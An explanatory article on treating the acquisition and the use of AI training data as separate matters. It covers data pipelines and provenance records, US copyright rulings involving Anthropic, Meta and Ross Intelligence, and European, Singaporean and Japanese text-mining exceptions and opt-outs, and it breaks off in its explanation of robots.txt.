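# Acquisition and use of AI training data as separate objects of oversight

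## The path from source to trained model

Training data is the text, images, sound and other material that developers use to build artificial intelligence models. A language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a very large set of random numbers called weights. A training program feeds it passages of text, measures how far its predictions are from the text that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many millions of times. The organisation that runs this process is the developer, and the full collection of data it assembles is the corpus. The deployer, which may be the same company or a customer, puts the finished model into use.

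A developer must acquire data before training on it, and people may object to one act but not the other. A novelist may accept that a company trains on her book but resent that it took the file from a pirate site. A hospital may gladly supply patient notes for research but protest when they end up in a commercial product. Courts have begun to make the same distinction. In its *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic, the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted training on books but did not excuse the developer's library of pirated copies.

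Acquisition means obtaining and first storing a copy of data, whether by purchase, licence, crawling, download, collection from users or generation. Use is what the holder then does with the data, chiefly training a model on it. Whether the holder breaches an acquisition rule depends on how it obtained the data. An example is a ban on copying from a shadow library (a website that offers copyrighted books or papers for download without permission). Whether the holder breaches a use rule, such as "for research only", depends on what it does with the data, regardless of how it obtained the data.

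### One article, step by step

An article on a public website has to be found before it can become training data, and often someone other than the developer finds it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, held more than 250 billion of them when the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) described it as a particularly common source of training text. For *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, the developers looked up Turkish pages in the index of each monthly crawl and then requested only the parts of the archive files that contained them. Finding a page therefore leaves an index entry, and fetching it leaves a file on the developer's disk and a request in the archive's server log. The article's publisher can see in its own log that Common Crawl's robot visited, but cannot see which developers later took the page from the archive.

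Developers also scrape sites directly, download ready-made collections such as Wikipedia's backups, buy licences, draw on their own users' data and, in some cases, copy from shadow libraries. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, bought millions of print books, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Such a purchase leaves a PDF, a catalogue entry and any invoices the buyer kept. An unlawful source can also come with quite good records. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and for two of the three pirate collections it also downloaded a separate catalogue with fields for title, author and ISBN.

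Storing data usually leaves a dated file, but not always. The makers of LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images, downloaded the images to filter them, then discarded them and published a list of links. Each developer who wants the images must therefore acquire them again, perhaps from pages that have since changed.

The developer then filters the collected pages, and the article may well be dropped at this stage. In a single pass, the *MoganBert-TR* pipeline extracts the main text from the raw page, checks its language and quality, masks personal details and writes out a clean file. It then removes near-duplicates. The corpus for *Mecellem Models* (2026), a family of Turkish legal language models, shrank from 132.6 million documents to 72.2 million in processing, a loss of about 46 per cent. Filtering produces a cleaned copy of each article it keeps, but no record of those it rejects unless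 the developer logs them. Without such a log, an outsider who finds the raw file in storage cannot tell whether the article got any further.

Filtering can also destroy evidence about where a document came from. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that cleaning sometimes removes the name of the author or copyright owner because developers treat such lines as repetitive clutter. Deduplication can also obscure a document's source. Anthropic held five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* from two pirate collections and at least one more that it had bought and scanned. If a program keeps only one copy, the text that reaches the model is much the same whichever it keeps, but the choice matters a good deal under a rule about acquisition. The copy can be traced to its source only if a source label stays with the file.

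Mixing determines how much of each source the model will see. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open language model, reports that the developers cut a pool of about nine trillion tokens (the word fragments into which software splits text) to a training mix of six trillion, and deliberately repeated some of the better material. This step leaves a record of the sources and their weights, but the published version can be a reconstruction. The *Olmo 3* team set out to publish its data, yet the mixes it released are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled.

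*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training setup in which software joins documents with a separator between them and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, so half of an article may sit next to the end of someone else's. Training leaves logs, the random seeds that set the order of the data, and checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights taken during training. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports saving 360 checkpoints of over 100 gigabytes each, more than 36 terabytes in all, of which only 120 had been uploaded because of a lack of storage.

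Rerunning an ordinary training run is not a reliable way to check such records, because the result can differ even with the same data and recipe. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. Ordinary data loaders also change the order of the batches when the number of machines changes. Donaghy and colleagues had to fix all of these choices to make a small model whose training steps others can replay exactly. They published its data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a single hash (a short fingerprint) for the whole run. Outsiders can read most developers' training logs if the developer allows it, but they cannot recompute them.

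Deployment adds records of what users asked and what the model answered, which can become evidence. In January 2026, a US judge upheld an order that OpenAI produce twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations in a copyright suit (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The plaintiffs wanted to use them to show that the model repeats its training text and competes with it.

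The earlier copies may still exist after training. Major developers often keep their training datasets for future projects, according to public reporting that the Copyright Office cites, and Anthropic planned to "store everything forever". Deleting the corpus after training removes copies that rights holders may not want kept, but it also removes the best evidence auditors could use to determine what the model learned from.

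### Provenance and lineage

The traces fall into two kinds of record, provenance and lineage. Provenance records where data came from, who supplied it, how and on what terms. Lineage records what happened to it afterwards, including filtering, mixing and the training runs it entered. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, and complain that people often treat the words as synonyms. Darapaneni and colleagues use provenance as the wider term, which includes lineage. The narrow sense suits this subject better because an acquisition rule depends mostly on provenance, while a use rule needs provenance to show the terms attached to the data and lineage to show whether the developer kept to them.

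Existing maps of the process do not separate acquisition from use. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) divides what it calls the generative-AI supply chain into eight stages, from the creation of a work, through dataset collection, training and deployment, to the later adjustment of the model's behaviour. Collection and curation share a single stage, so the boundary between acquisition and use falls within that stage. This grouping reflects engineering practice, where one script may fetch a page and filter it within the same second. As a result, a developer's logs may not be organised around the distinction that matters to a regulator.

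### Where the line is hard to draw

Training itself involves copying. Anthropic's engineers copied each chosen book from the library into a training set, made a cleaned version, converted that version into tokens, and copied the tokens so many times during training that the company called it impractical even to estimate the number. If each of these copies counted as an acquisition, every rule on use would become a rule on acquisition. The word "first" in the definition prevents this by limiting acquisition to the first stored copy, so that the copies training requires count as use.

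Whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data is disputed. The U.S. Copyright Office says that if a model can reproduce a work that wasn't in the prompt, the work must exist in some form in the weights, and people who later copy those weights may also infringe. On that view, someone who downloads a trained model may acquire a copy of a book without ever seeing the training corpus. But in November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion are not infringing copies, because the model neither stores nor reproduces its training images. An argument from file size supports the same side. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the Copyright Office that Stable Diffusion's weights take up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set takes up about 80,000. The weights are therefore too small to store the whole training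 set, but they could still store some of it.

Anthropic also kept pirated books after deciding not to train on them, or not to do so again. A training rule does not cover such copies, but an acquisition rule applies from the day they are obtained. Authors Alliance, an authors' group, pointed out that the distinction between library copies and training copies cannot be applied if no one can say which works went into training. The court complained that Anthropic had resisted putting that information in the record. Anthropic had earlier produced a spreadsheet showing the composition of its data mixes, and then took it back.

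Data from users poses a different problem because a company can begin training on data it already holds. For example, it may collect conversations to run a chat service and later train on them. The training is a new use of the data, but it may also raise a question about acquisition, since what the company told users at the time is arguably part of how it obtained the data. A misleading notice would then taint the acquisition as well. Web crawling can raise the same difficulty. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for search and training and lets site owners block either one, but if a site allows both, the company may use one crawl for both purposes. In that case, the site's server log records the visit but not its purpose.

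A developer who trains a model on another model's output acquires the data by generating it. The provenance record may be accurate but list only the source model and the date. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that proprietary material the first model took in by accident can pass to the second, adding another layer of unknown sources. It is unclear how far back an acquisition rule should reach. If it covers only the last transfer, a developer could evade it by training an intermediate model on a shadow library and then using that model's output as training data. If it covers every earlier stage, hardly any developer could show compliance, because the developers of the leading models do not disclose their sources. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), an article on copyright along the supply chain, similarly argues that whether a system's output is fair use can depend on how its developer assembled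 the training data several stages earlier.

Finally, a deployed system may fetch pages live. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents when a user asks a question and places them in the prompt, so acquisition and use happen within seconds of each other and the model's weights do not change. A ban on training does not cover this. An access rule might, but companies may dispute that. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to state which robots may visit. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed language from its documentation about complying with robots.txt when a ChatGPT user triggers a fetch. OpenAI reasoned that a fetch at a user's request is not automated crawling. A deployer can at least record which passages the system retrieved, from which documents and under which access filter.

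### An invented corpus

The following corpus is invented and describes no real developer. It holds 1,000,000 documents, and the developer trains a commercial model on all of them:

- 200,000 books that it bought and scanned
- 150,000 books from a shadow library
- 50,000 clinical notes that a hospital supplied for research only
- 600,000 web pages

Sixty thousand of the web pages carry a no-training signal, a machine-readable statement that others may fetch the page but not train on it. The developer also got around a paywall to fetch 20,000 of these pages.

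If the law permits training on books, the no-training signal binds the developer, and downloading from the shadow library and bypassing the paywall both breach an acquisition rule, then the documents sort as follows.

| | No use rule breached | Use rule breached |
|---|---|---|
| **No acquisition rule breached** | 740,000 (200,000 scanned books; 540,000 web pages) | 90,000 (50,000 clinical notes; 40,000 web pages with a no-training signal) |
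| **Acquisition rule breached** | 150,000 (shadow-library books) | 20,000 (web pages with a no-training signal, taken from behind a paywall) |

In total, 170,000 documents breach an acquisition rule and 110,000 breach a use rule, but only 20,000 breach both. An overseer who enforced only the acquisition rules would miss 90,000 documents, and one who enforced only the use rules would miss 150,000.

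The numbers were easy to sort because they came with labels. Once tokenized, a scanned novel and the same novel from a shadow library are nearly identical, and the text of a clinical note may not show that the hospital meant it for research. Is a rule on how developers acquire data more useful to an overseer than a rule on how they use it? And what records would let an outsider check whether a developer has complied with either?

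## US copyright rulings on obtaining copies and on training

US copyright law has no separate rules for acquiring training data and for training on it. The Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, and a developer copies a book when it downloads the file, when it scans the pages and again when it trains on the text. A developer without permission usually relies on fair use as its defence for all of these copies. But judges have reached different results for different copies, and they disagree about how much the source of a copy matters.

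### Fair use

Fair use lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances, such as quoting a novel in a review. Section 107 of the Act tells judges to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial (a use that gives the material a new purpose or character is "transformative", and more likely to be fair)
- the nature of the work, with stronger protection for novels than for factual writing
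- the amount copied, compared with what the purpose required
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

Judges weigh the fair use factors together, with no fixed formula. Section 107 does not mention whether the copier obtained the work lawfully, and the Supreme Court has given mixed guidance. In Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises (1985), the Court counted a magazine's knowing use of a purloined manuscript against it. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the Court doubted that a copier's bad faith matters at all.

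The US Supreme Court ruled in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023) that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. A judge therefore has to identify the use before deciding whether it is fair. If downloading a book and training on it are a single use, a good reason for training may also justify the download, but if they are two uses, the download needs its own justification. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in San Francisco disagreed on this question in rulings issued within two days of each other.

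### Three acts in Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from shadow libraries and, in some cases, also bought. They did not allege that Claude had shown users infringing text, so the dispute concerned only copying inside the company. Judge William Alsup decided most of the case on 23 June 2025, before any trial. He examined three acts separately: training, scanning books Anthropic had bought, and keeping a library of pirated copies. The table follows the summary of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* in the U.S. Copyright Office's index of fair use decisions.

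| Factor | Training | Scanning purchased books | Keeping pirated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative" and compared the model to a person who reads many books to learn to write new ones. The second factor counted against Anthropic for all three acts because it had chosen the authors' books for their expressive qualities. Anthropic had copied the books whole and did not need any particular one, but Alsup found that training reasonably required a large amount of good writing. He declined to count two market harms that the authors alleged, an explosion of competing books made possible by language models and the loss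 of the chance to sell licences for training.

The court found the scanning fair on the more modest ground that Anthropic destroyed each print copy after scanning it, and so ended up with the same number of copies in a searchable form that took less space. The court wrote, "One replaced the other" (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2025). The Authors Guild objects that earlier decisions against the music resale service ReDigi and the Internet Archive had established that changing a work's format is not transformative. Those decisions support the objection less than they appear to, because ReDigi's customers resold digital files and the Internet Archive lent its scans to the public, while Anthropic did not share its scans.

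Alsup found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. He judged Anthropic's purpose by what it did with the books, not by its statement that it had taken them to train models. He wrote that its "objective conduct was to seek 'all the books in the world'" (quoted in IPWatchdog, 2025, an intellectual property trade publication), and it kept books even after deciding not to train on them. The third factor counted against Anthropic because it had no right to hold any part of these books indefinitely in case some proved useful. On the fourth, Alsup reasoned that the market for books would collapse if people could take a work they could have bought just because they loosely intended a transformative use later.

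Anthropic did train on some of the pirated books, and it argued that the downloads were a step towards that fair use. Courts had accepted similar arguments in Sega v. Accolade and Sony v. Connectix, where companies copied a rival's software to study how it worked. Judges excused the intermediate copies because the final purpose was legitimate. But as Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains, the companies in those cases had bought the products they copied and made the further copies solely to learn what compatibility required. Anthropic had started from unauthorised copies and had not put them straight into training. Alsup wrote, "Not every copy was even necessary nor used for training LLMs."

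Anthropic later bought print copies of some books that it had pirated. Alsup held that this could not absolve it of liability for the earlier copying, although it might reduce the damages. A copier infringes when it makes the copy, so a later purchase does not authorise that copy. Anyone checking compliance therefore needs the file's source label and the date on which the developer first stored it, as well as proof of purchase.

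Alsup's holding covers a library that the company meant to keep. He did not have to decide the case of a developer that downloads a pirated book, trains on it at once and deletes it, and Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, reads the order as leaving that question open. But Alsup doubted that any developer could show that it needed to download a book from a pirate site when it could have bought a copy, and he described such piracy as "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer used the copy immediately and then threw it away.

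### Kadrey v. Meta and the purpose of a download

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on a suit by thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, against Meta, which develops the Llama models. Meta had discussed licences with publishers before it turned to shadow libraries. The authors argued that the judge should assess the downloads separately from the training, and that Meta could not claim fair use because it had not started from an authorised copy.

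Chhabria rejected both points. He accepted that downloading a book is a different act from copying it during training, but held that a judge must consider the download in light of its ultimate purpose. Because the training was transformative, he reasoned, the download was too. He also thought that calling the download "piracy" assumed what the authors had to prove, because judges apply fair use to decide whether an unauthorised copy is unlawful.

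Chhabria still considered the source somewhat relevant. It could show bad faith, although he noted that the law is unsettled on whether bad faith matters. It could also matter if Meta's downloads had helped the people who run shadow libraries, for instance by supporting the distribution of pirated books, but the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of that. The source did not change the outcome, and Meta won on the training claim.

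The judges disagree partly because the facts differed. Alsup had evidence that Anthropic wanted a permanent library for many purposes, while Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as having a single purpose. But the judges also differ on the law. A developer might download a novel that it could have bought, train on it the same night and delete the file. Under Chhabria's reasoning, the download shares the purpose of the training, whereas under Alsup's it almost certainly infringes regardless of how the developer later uses the file.

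Chhabria's approach is the stricter of the two for a developer that buys its books. Alsup found that training did not harm the market, so a developer that buys and scans everything faces little legal risk under his approach. Chhabria criticised him for dismissing the fourth fair use factor, which concerns market harm. In Chhabria's view, a model that can generate large numbers of romances or thrillers may reduce sales of the books it was trained on, even without repeating a sentence from them. He expected this "market dilution" to make training without permission unlawful in many circumstances. Meta won largely because the plaintiffs had barely argued the point and had no evidence for it. Llama would not reproduce more than about fifty words from any of their books, and Chhabria, like Alsup, refused to count lost licence fees for training as market harm.

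Alsup was the stricter of the two judges about the source of the copies, but the more lenient about training. The two approaches also require different evidence. An author who relies on Alsup's reasoning about pirated libraries needs to show which files the developer held and where they came from. An author who relies on market dilution has to show how the model affected book sales, which even a complete record of the training data would not establish.

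In May 2025, the month before both rulings, the Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, which does not bind the courts. The Office took a position between the two rulings. It concluded that, under the first factor, knowingly using a dataset of pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use without being decisive. Because this depends on what the developer knew, one that downloads a ready-made collection without asking what is in it might be better placed than one that kept careful notes, unless judges treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Office was closer to Chhabria on market dilution, which it accepted as a possible harm under the fourth factor.

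### What Anthropic paid for

Alsup's order left the damages for the pirated library to a trial, including whether Anthropic had infringed wilfully, according to *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. A US copyright owner who has registered a work in time can claim statutory damages without proving loss. These normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

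In July 2025, Alsup allowed the three authors to represent other owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two shadow libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic had also downloaded a catalogue for each of these collections. Alsup did not extend the class to Books3, a third collection that had poorer records and no downloaded catalogue. An owner's chance of joining the suit therefore depended partly on the quality of the records for the collection that held their books.

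Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in the late summer of 2025, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement pays roughly $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. It covers only about 482,000 works from a library of more than seven million files because each work had to have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and its owner had to have registered it with the Copyright Office within set time limits. Statutory damages for the same works would have ranged from about $362 million at the minimum to about $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement, so the company had good reason not to leave the amount to a jury.

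The agreement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies made from them, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence. It did not require Anthropic to delete or retrain a model, a remedy US regulators have sometimes imposed in cases about personal data. The copyright owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying but kept any claims over Claude's outputs, and they did not license future training.

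The settlement therefore compensated for how Anthropic acquired the books, and Alsup's ruling that training was fair use stayed in place. The settlement also produced a public, searchable list of the works it covers. The list can show an author that Anthropic downloaded her book, but not whether any model was trained on it.

### Bought from a contractor and still unfair

In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, the developer paid for its training text but lost because of how it used that text. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross wanted to build a competing search tool. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Ross first asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train on Westlaw's content and was refused. Ross then bought its training material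 from a contractor, LegalEase Solutions.

LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. Software converted the memos into training data, from which Ross's program learned what makes a passage a good answer. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes because the headnotes made the questions easy to frame. The "great" passages were most often those Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's program therefore learned from Westlaw editors' choices of which passage answers a question, as well as from their wording.

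In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled largely for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025). He had refused in 2023 to decide most of the case without a jury, but changed his mind. This was the first time a US court had reached a conclusion on fair use in AI training, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*. Ross's expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely matched the memo questions but differed from the judicial opinions they summarized. Bibas compared the texts and found that any reasonable juror would have to conclude that Ross's contractors had copied 2,243 headnotes.

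The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026, in the first appellate decision on fair use in AI training. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for protection and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose while aiming to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised its service against Westlaw's, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

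Ross's main argument resembled the one that succeeded for Anthropic and Meta. Westlaw shows its headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross only trained on them and showed its users passages from public opinions. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the decision, the judges accepted that the training step arguably made the purpose slightly different, but they looked at what the training was for. Ross's product helped people find relevant law, as Westlaw's headnotes do, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best".

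The appeals court was also stricter than Bibas about the third factor, the amount copied, which he had counted in Ross's favour because the public never received the headnotes. Ross told the appeals court that it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,000. By Brinsa's account, the judges asked whether Ross had needed to copy them. Ross had some ten million copyright-free judicial opinions from which its contractors could have written their own questions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Alsup had applied a similar test to Anthropic when he asked whether it could have bought the books it downloaded.

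Ross is an imperfect example of lawful acquisition followed by unlawful use. On appeal, the company did not dispute that the contractors' copying counted as its own, so its payment to LegalEase did not protect it. Brinsa describes a footnote in which the court recounts how Ross tried several times to get into Westlaw improperly. The company tried to use the credentials of a law firm that had invested in it, after being told that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a solo practitioner, and another used a student account while hiding whom he worked for. The court said that, to the extent good faith still matters to fair use, this conduct counted against Ross. The decision would probably have been the same without this conduct, because the judges relied on the product's purpose and its place in the market.

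The case also shows that an invoice is limited evidence of provenance. A record of "25,000 memos, bought from LegalEase" would have been accurate but would not have shown any link to Westlaw. The copying came to light when people compared the memos with the headnotes line by line.

Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned existing passages. Lawyers disagree about how far her reasoning reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for the Copyright Alliance, a group of rights holders, and argues that the ruling should concern companies sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express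 an idea. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the decision almost immediately in pending AI suits.

The decision seems most dangerous for developers whose product serves the same purpose as the material they trained on. A chatbot that summarises the news for people who would otherwise read a newspaper is fairly similar to Ross. A general model that learned grammar and facts from a detective novel is much less similar, and the novelist would more naturally argue market dilution. The decision does not bind the courts in California, where the authors sued Anthropic and Meta.

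### Uploading while downloading

Chhabria's ruling left one claim against Meta unresolved, and that claim concerns acquisition more directly than anything he had decided. Meta obtained books from shadow libraries through BitTorrent, a system in which users exchange pieces of files. A user's program normally uploads the pieces it already has while it downloads the rest (leeching), and it may keep uploading after the download is complete (seeding). The authors suing Meta say that it distributed pirated books to strangers in this way. Distribution is a separate right of the copyright owner, so a ruling that Meta could copy the books for training does not by itself resolve the claim.

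In 2026, Meta replied that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of its fair use. It said that BitTorrent was a more efficient and reliable way to get the datasets and, for the shadow library Anna's Archive, the only way to get them in bulk. According to Van der Sar's article *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*, on the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak, three more plaintiffs are now contesting this defence: Chicken Soup for the Soul, the academic publisher Cognella, and the journalist John Carreyrou's company Cambronne. Chhabria is also hearing their cases.

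Chhabria held that a download takes on the purpose of the training that follows, and Meta's defence extends this reasoning by arguing that an upload takes on the purpose of the download. This is hard to accept in full, because Meta copied the books to train on them, while the strangers who received pieces from Meta presumably wanted the books for themselves. The uploads may also provide the evidence Chhabria found missing in 2025 that Meta helped shadow libraries distribute their copies.

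Much will depend on whether Meta could have downloaded without uploading. If it could, its argument rests on convenience, which the Third Circuit rejected as a justification in Ross. Evidence handed over in discovery has already shown that a Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding (uploading after a download finishes), though it apparently did not stop leeching (uploading during the download). The script suggests that people at Meta saw uploading as a problem and could control at least part of it, but it does not prove that they could have prevented leeching.

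To try to settle the point, the three plaintiffs subpoenaed Meta's competitors OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 for details of every BitTorrent client the companies had used since 2019 and of any efforts to prevent seeding. The plaintiffs argued that if OpenAI had suppressed uploads, then uploading, supposedly an inherent feature of BitTorrent, "was a setting Meta declined to change". Both companies refused. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that clients differ in their default settings and in whether a user can change them, so its own client would show nothing about Meta's. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson agreed in September. He reasoned that an expert could examine the client software directly and that the plaintiffs could ask the shadow libraries whether they offered bulk downloads by other means.

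Hixson was more willing to order disclosure of Meta's own records. On 11 September 2026, he ordered the company to give Kadrey and the other authors the command history of every server it had used for torrenting, including rented machines. These histories list the commands operators typed, so they may show how someone installed the torrent client and whether anyone changed its upload settings. Meta had argued that the log files it had already supplied were enough. The authors had obtained extra discovery on the subject because Meta admitted in early 2025 that it had held back relevant documents until after the deadline.

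In a separate suit against the chipmaker NVIDIA, authors alleged in a January 2026 amended complaint that a member of the company's data strategy team had written to Anna's Archive about fast access to its collection. According to the complaint, Anna's Archive warned that its books were illegally obtained, and NVIDIA's managers approved the plan within days. If the messages are genuine, they are evidence that NVIDIA knew about the source, which would matter under the Copyright Office's approach even if the company never uploaded a file.

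The plaintiffs in Kadrey hope that the command histories will also identify exactly which books Meta took. Hixson issued his order more than three years into the lawsuit, after the court had ruled on whether Meta could train on the books.

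## Access conditions and opt-outs for web data

In the United States, a developer may not know whether its copying was lawful until a judge weighs the fair use factors. Legislators in the European Union, Singapore and Japan have written specific copyright exceptions that cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. A developer can check its plans against these exceptions before collecting any data. But the exceptions have different conditions, so a corpus that is lawful in Japan may be unlawful in Germany.

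### What each exception depends on

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access, meaning they were entitled to access the copy they use. Copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of how to reserve it. A developer may keep copies made under Article 4 only as long as the mining requires, which would conflict with Anthropic's plan to store everything forever. EU courts have so far consistently treated AI training as a form of mining, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025).

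Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 puts more weight on access. Section 244 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a program. The Act gives getting around a paywall as an example of access that is not lawful. The user also generally may not knowingly work from a pirated copy. Owners cannot opt out, because another section voids any contract term that would exclude the exception. Section 244 also restricts use, since the user may not use the copies for anything other than computational data analysis.

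Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act depends mainly on the purpose of the use. It permits any necessary use of a work if the aim is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, or to let others enjoy them. It does not require lawful access, but it does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Under 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the source of the data can also matter. The agency said a developer may cause such harm by ignoring a robots.txt block to copy a database that the owner is likely to sell for analysis. It also warned that developers who knowingly collect data from pirate sites are more likely to be held responsible for infringing outputs.

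The invented corpus in the first section illustrates the difference. This comparison excludes the hospital's notes and assumes the developer knew the books came from a shadow library. Article 4 would not cover the 150,000 shadow-library books or the 60,000 web pages with a no-training signal, a total of 210,000 documents. Section 244 would cover the 40,000 of those pages that were open to anyone, leaving 170,000 documents uncovered. Article 30-4 would exclude no documents because of their source alone, although owners could still argue that the training harmed them unreasonably.

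Article 4 is also the hardest of these exceptions to check. An overseer has to know which signal each page carried on the day the developer copied it, and site owners change their signals.

### Two European cases on opt-outs

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, the non-profit association that created the LAION-5B list of captioned images. In 2021 LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency's website to check that the picture matched its description. The agency's terms, written in ordinary language, prohibited automated programs from downloading or scraping.

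A Hamburg court dismissed Robert Kneschke's suit against LAION in 2024 but leaned towards treating the natural-language sentence at issue as a valid opt-out. On 10 December 2025, Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal but disagreed with the lower court on that point, holding that an opt-out in natural language was not machine-readable, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* explains. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the judges required the owner to prove that there was a machine-readable opt-out and the user to prove compliance with it. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

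The appeal court also let LAION rely on the research exception, from which owners cannot opt out, even though companies may train on its dataset. The judges reasoned that those companies have no decisive influence over LAION. In LAION's case, this gives companies only a limited way around opt-outs, because they have to download the pictures themselves from LAION's links. For that they would normally need Article 4, which lets owners opt out. It would be harder to decide whether opt-outs apply if a non-profit collected the pictures and gave companies the files.

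The Court of Justice of the European Union is considering opt-outs in Like Company v. Google, its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, objects to Google's chatbot Gemini, which retrieves web pages to answer questions about the news. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, and the judges are now deliberating. Szpunar advised them not to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, press release, 2026).

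Szpunar gave his view on training anyway, though he warned in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that parts of it were provisional. He thinks Article 4 generally covers training language models, within two limits that Cornelißen sets out in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). Developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries or circumvent technical protections, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, and also a website's terms of service if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. Accepting terms of service may help photographers in Kneschke's position, because software processes ordinary sentences far better now than in 2021.

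Access conditions also matter when a chatbot retrieves articles live. In Szpunar's view, a chatbot can infringe a publisher's rights by getting around a paywall to fetch an article, or by following the article's wording so closely that nobody needs the original. The site run by Like Company is free to read and funded by advertising, as Rijo notes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026), so the company will probably have to rely on the second ground.

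Szpunar pointed owners who want to know whether a developer respected their opt-out to the public summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires. He called Like Company's questions about training hypothetical because the company could not show that its articles were in the corpus, which suggests that owners depend heavily on such disclosure.

### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when badly behaved crawlers could overload a small server. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a formal version in 2022. A crawler that follows it works like this:

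1. It requests the file robots.txt from the top level of the site.
2. It looks for the group of rules under its own name. If there is none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, which covers all other crawlers.
3. It compares the address of each page it wants with the Allow and Disallow lines in that group. The longest matching path wins.
4. It fetches the permitted pages and skips the rest.

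A site that wants to keep OpenAI's training crawler out of one folder would write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
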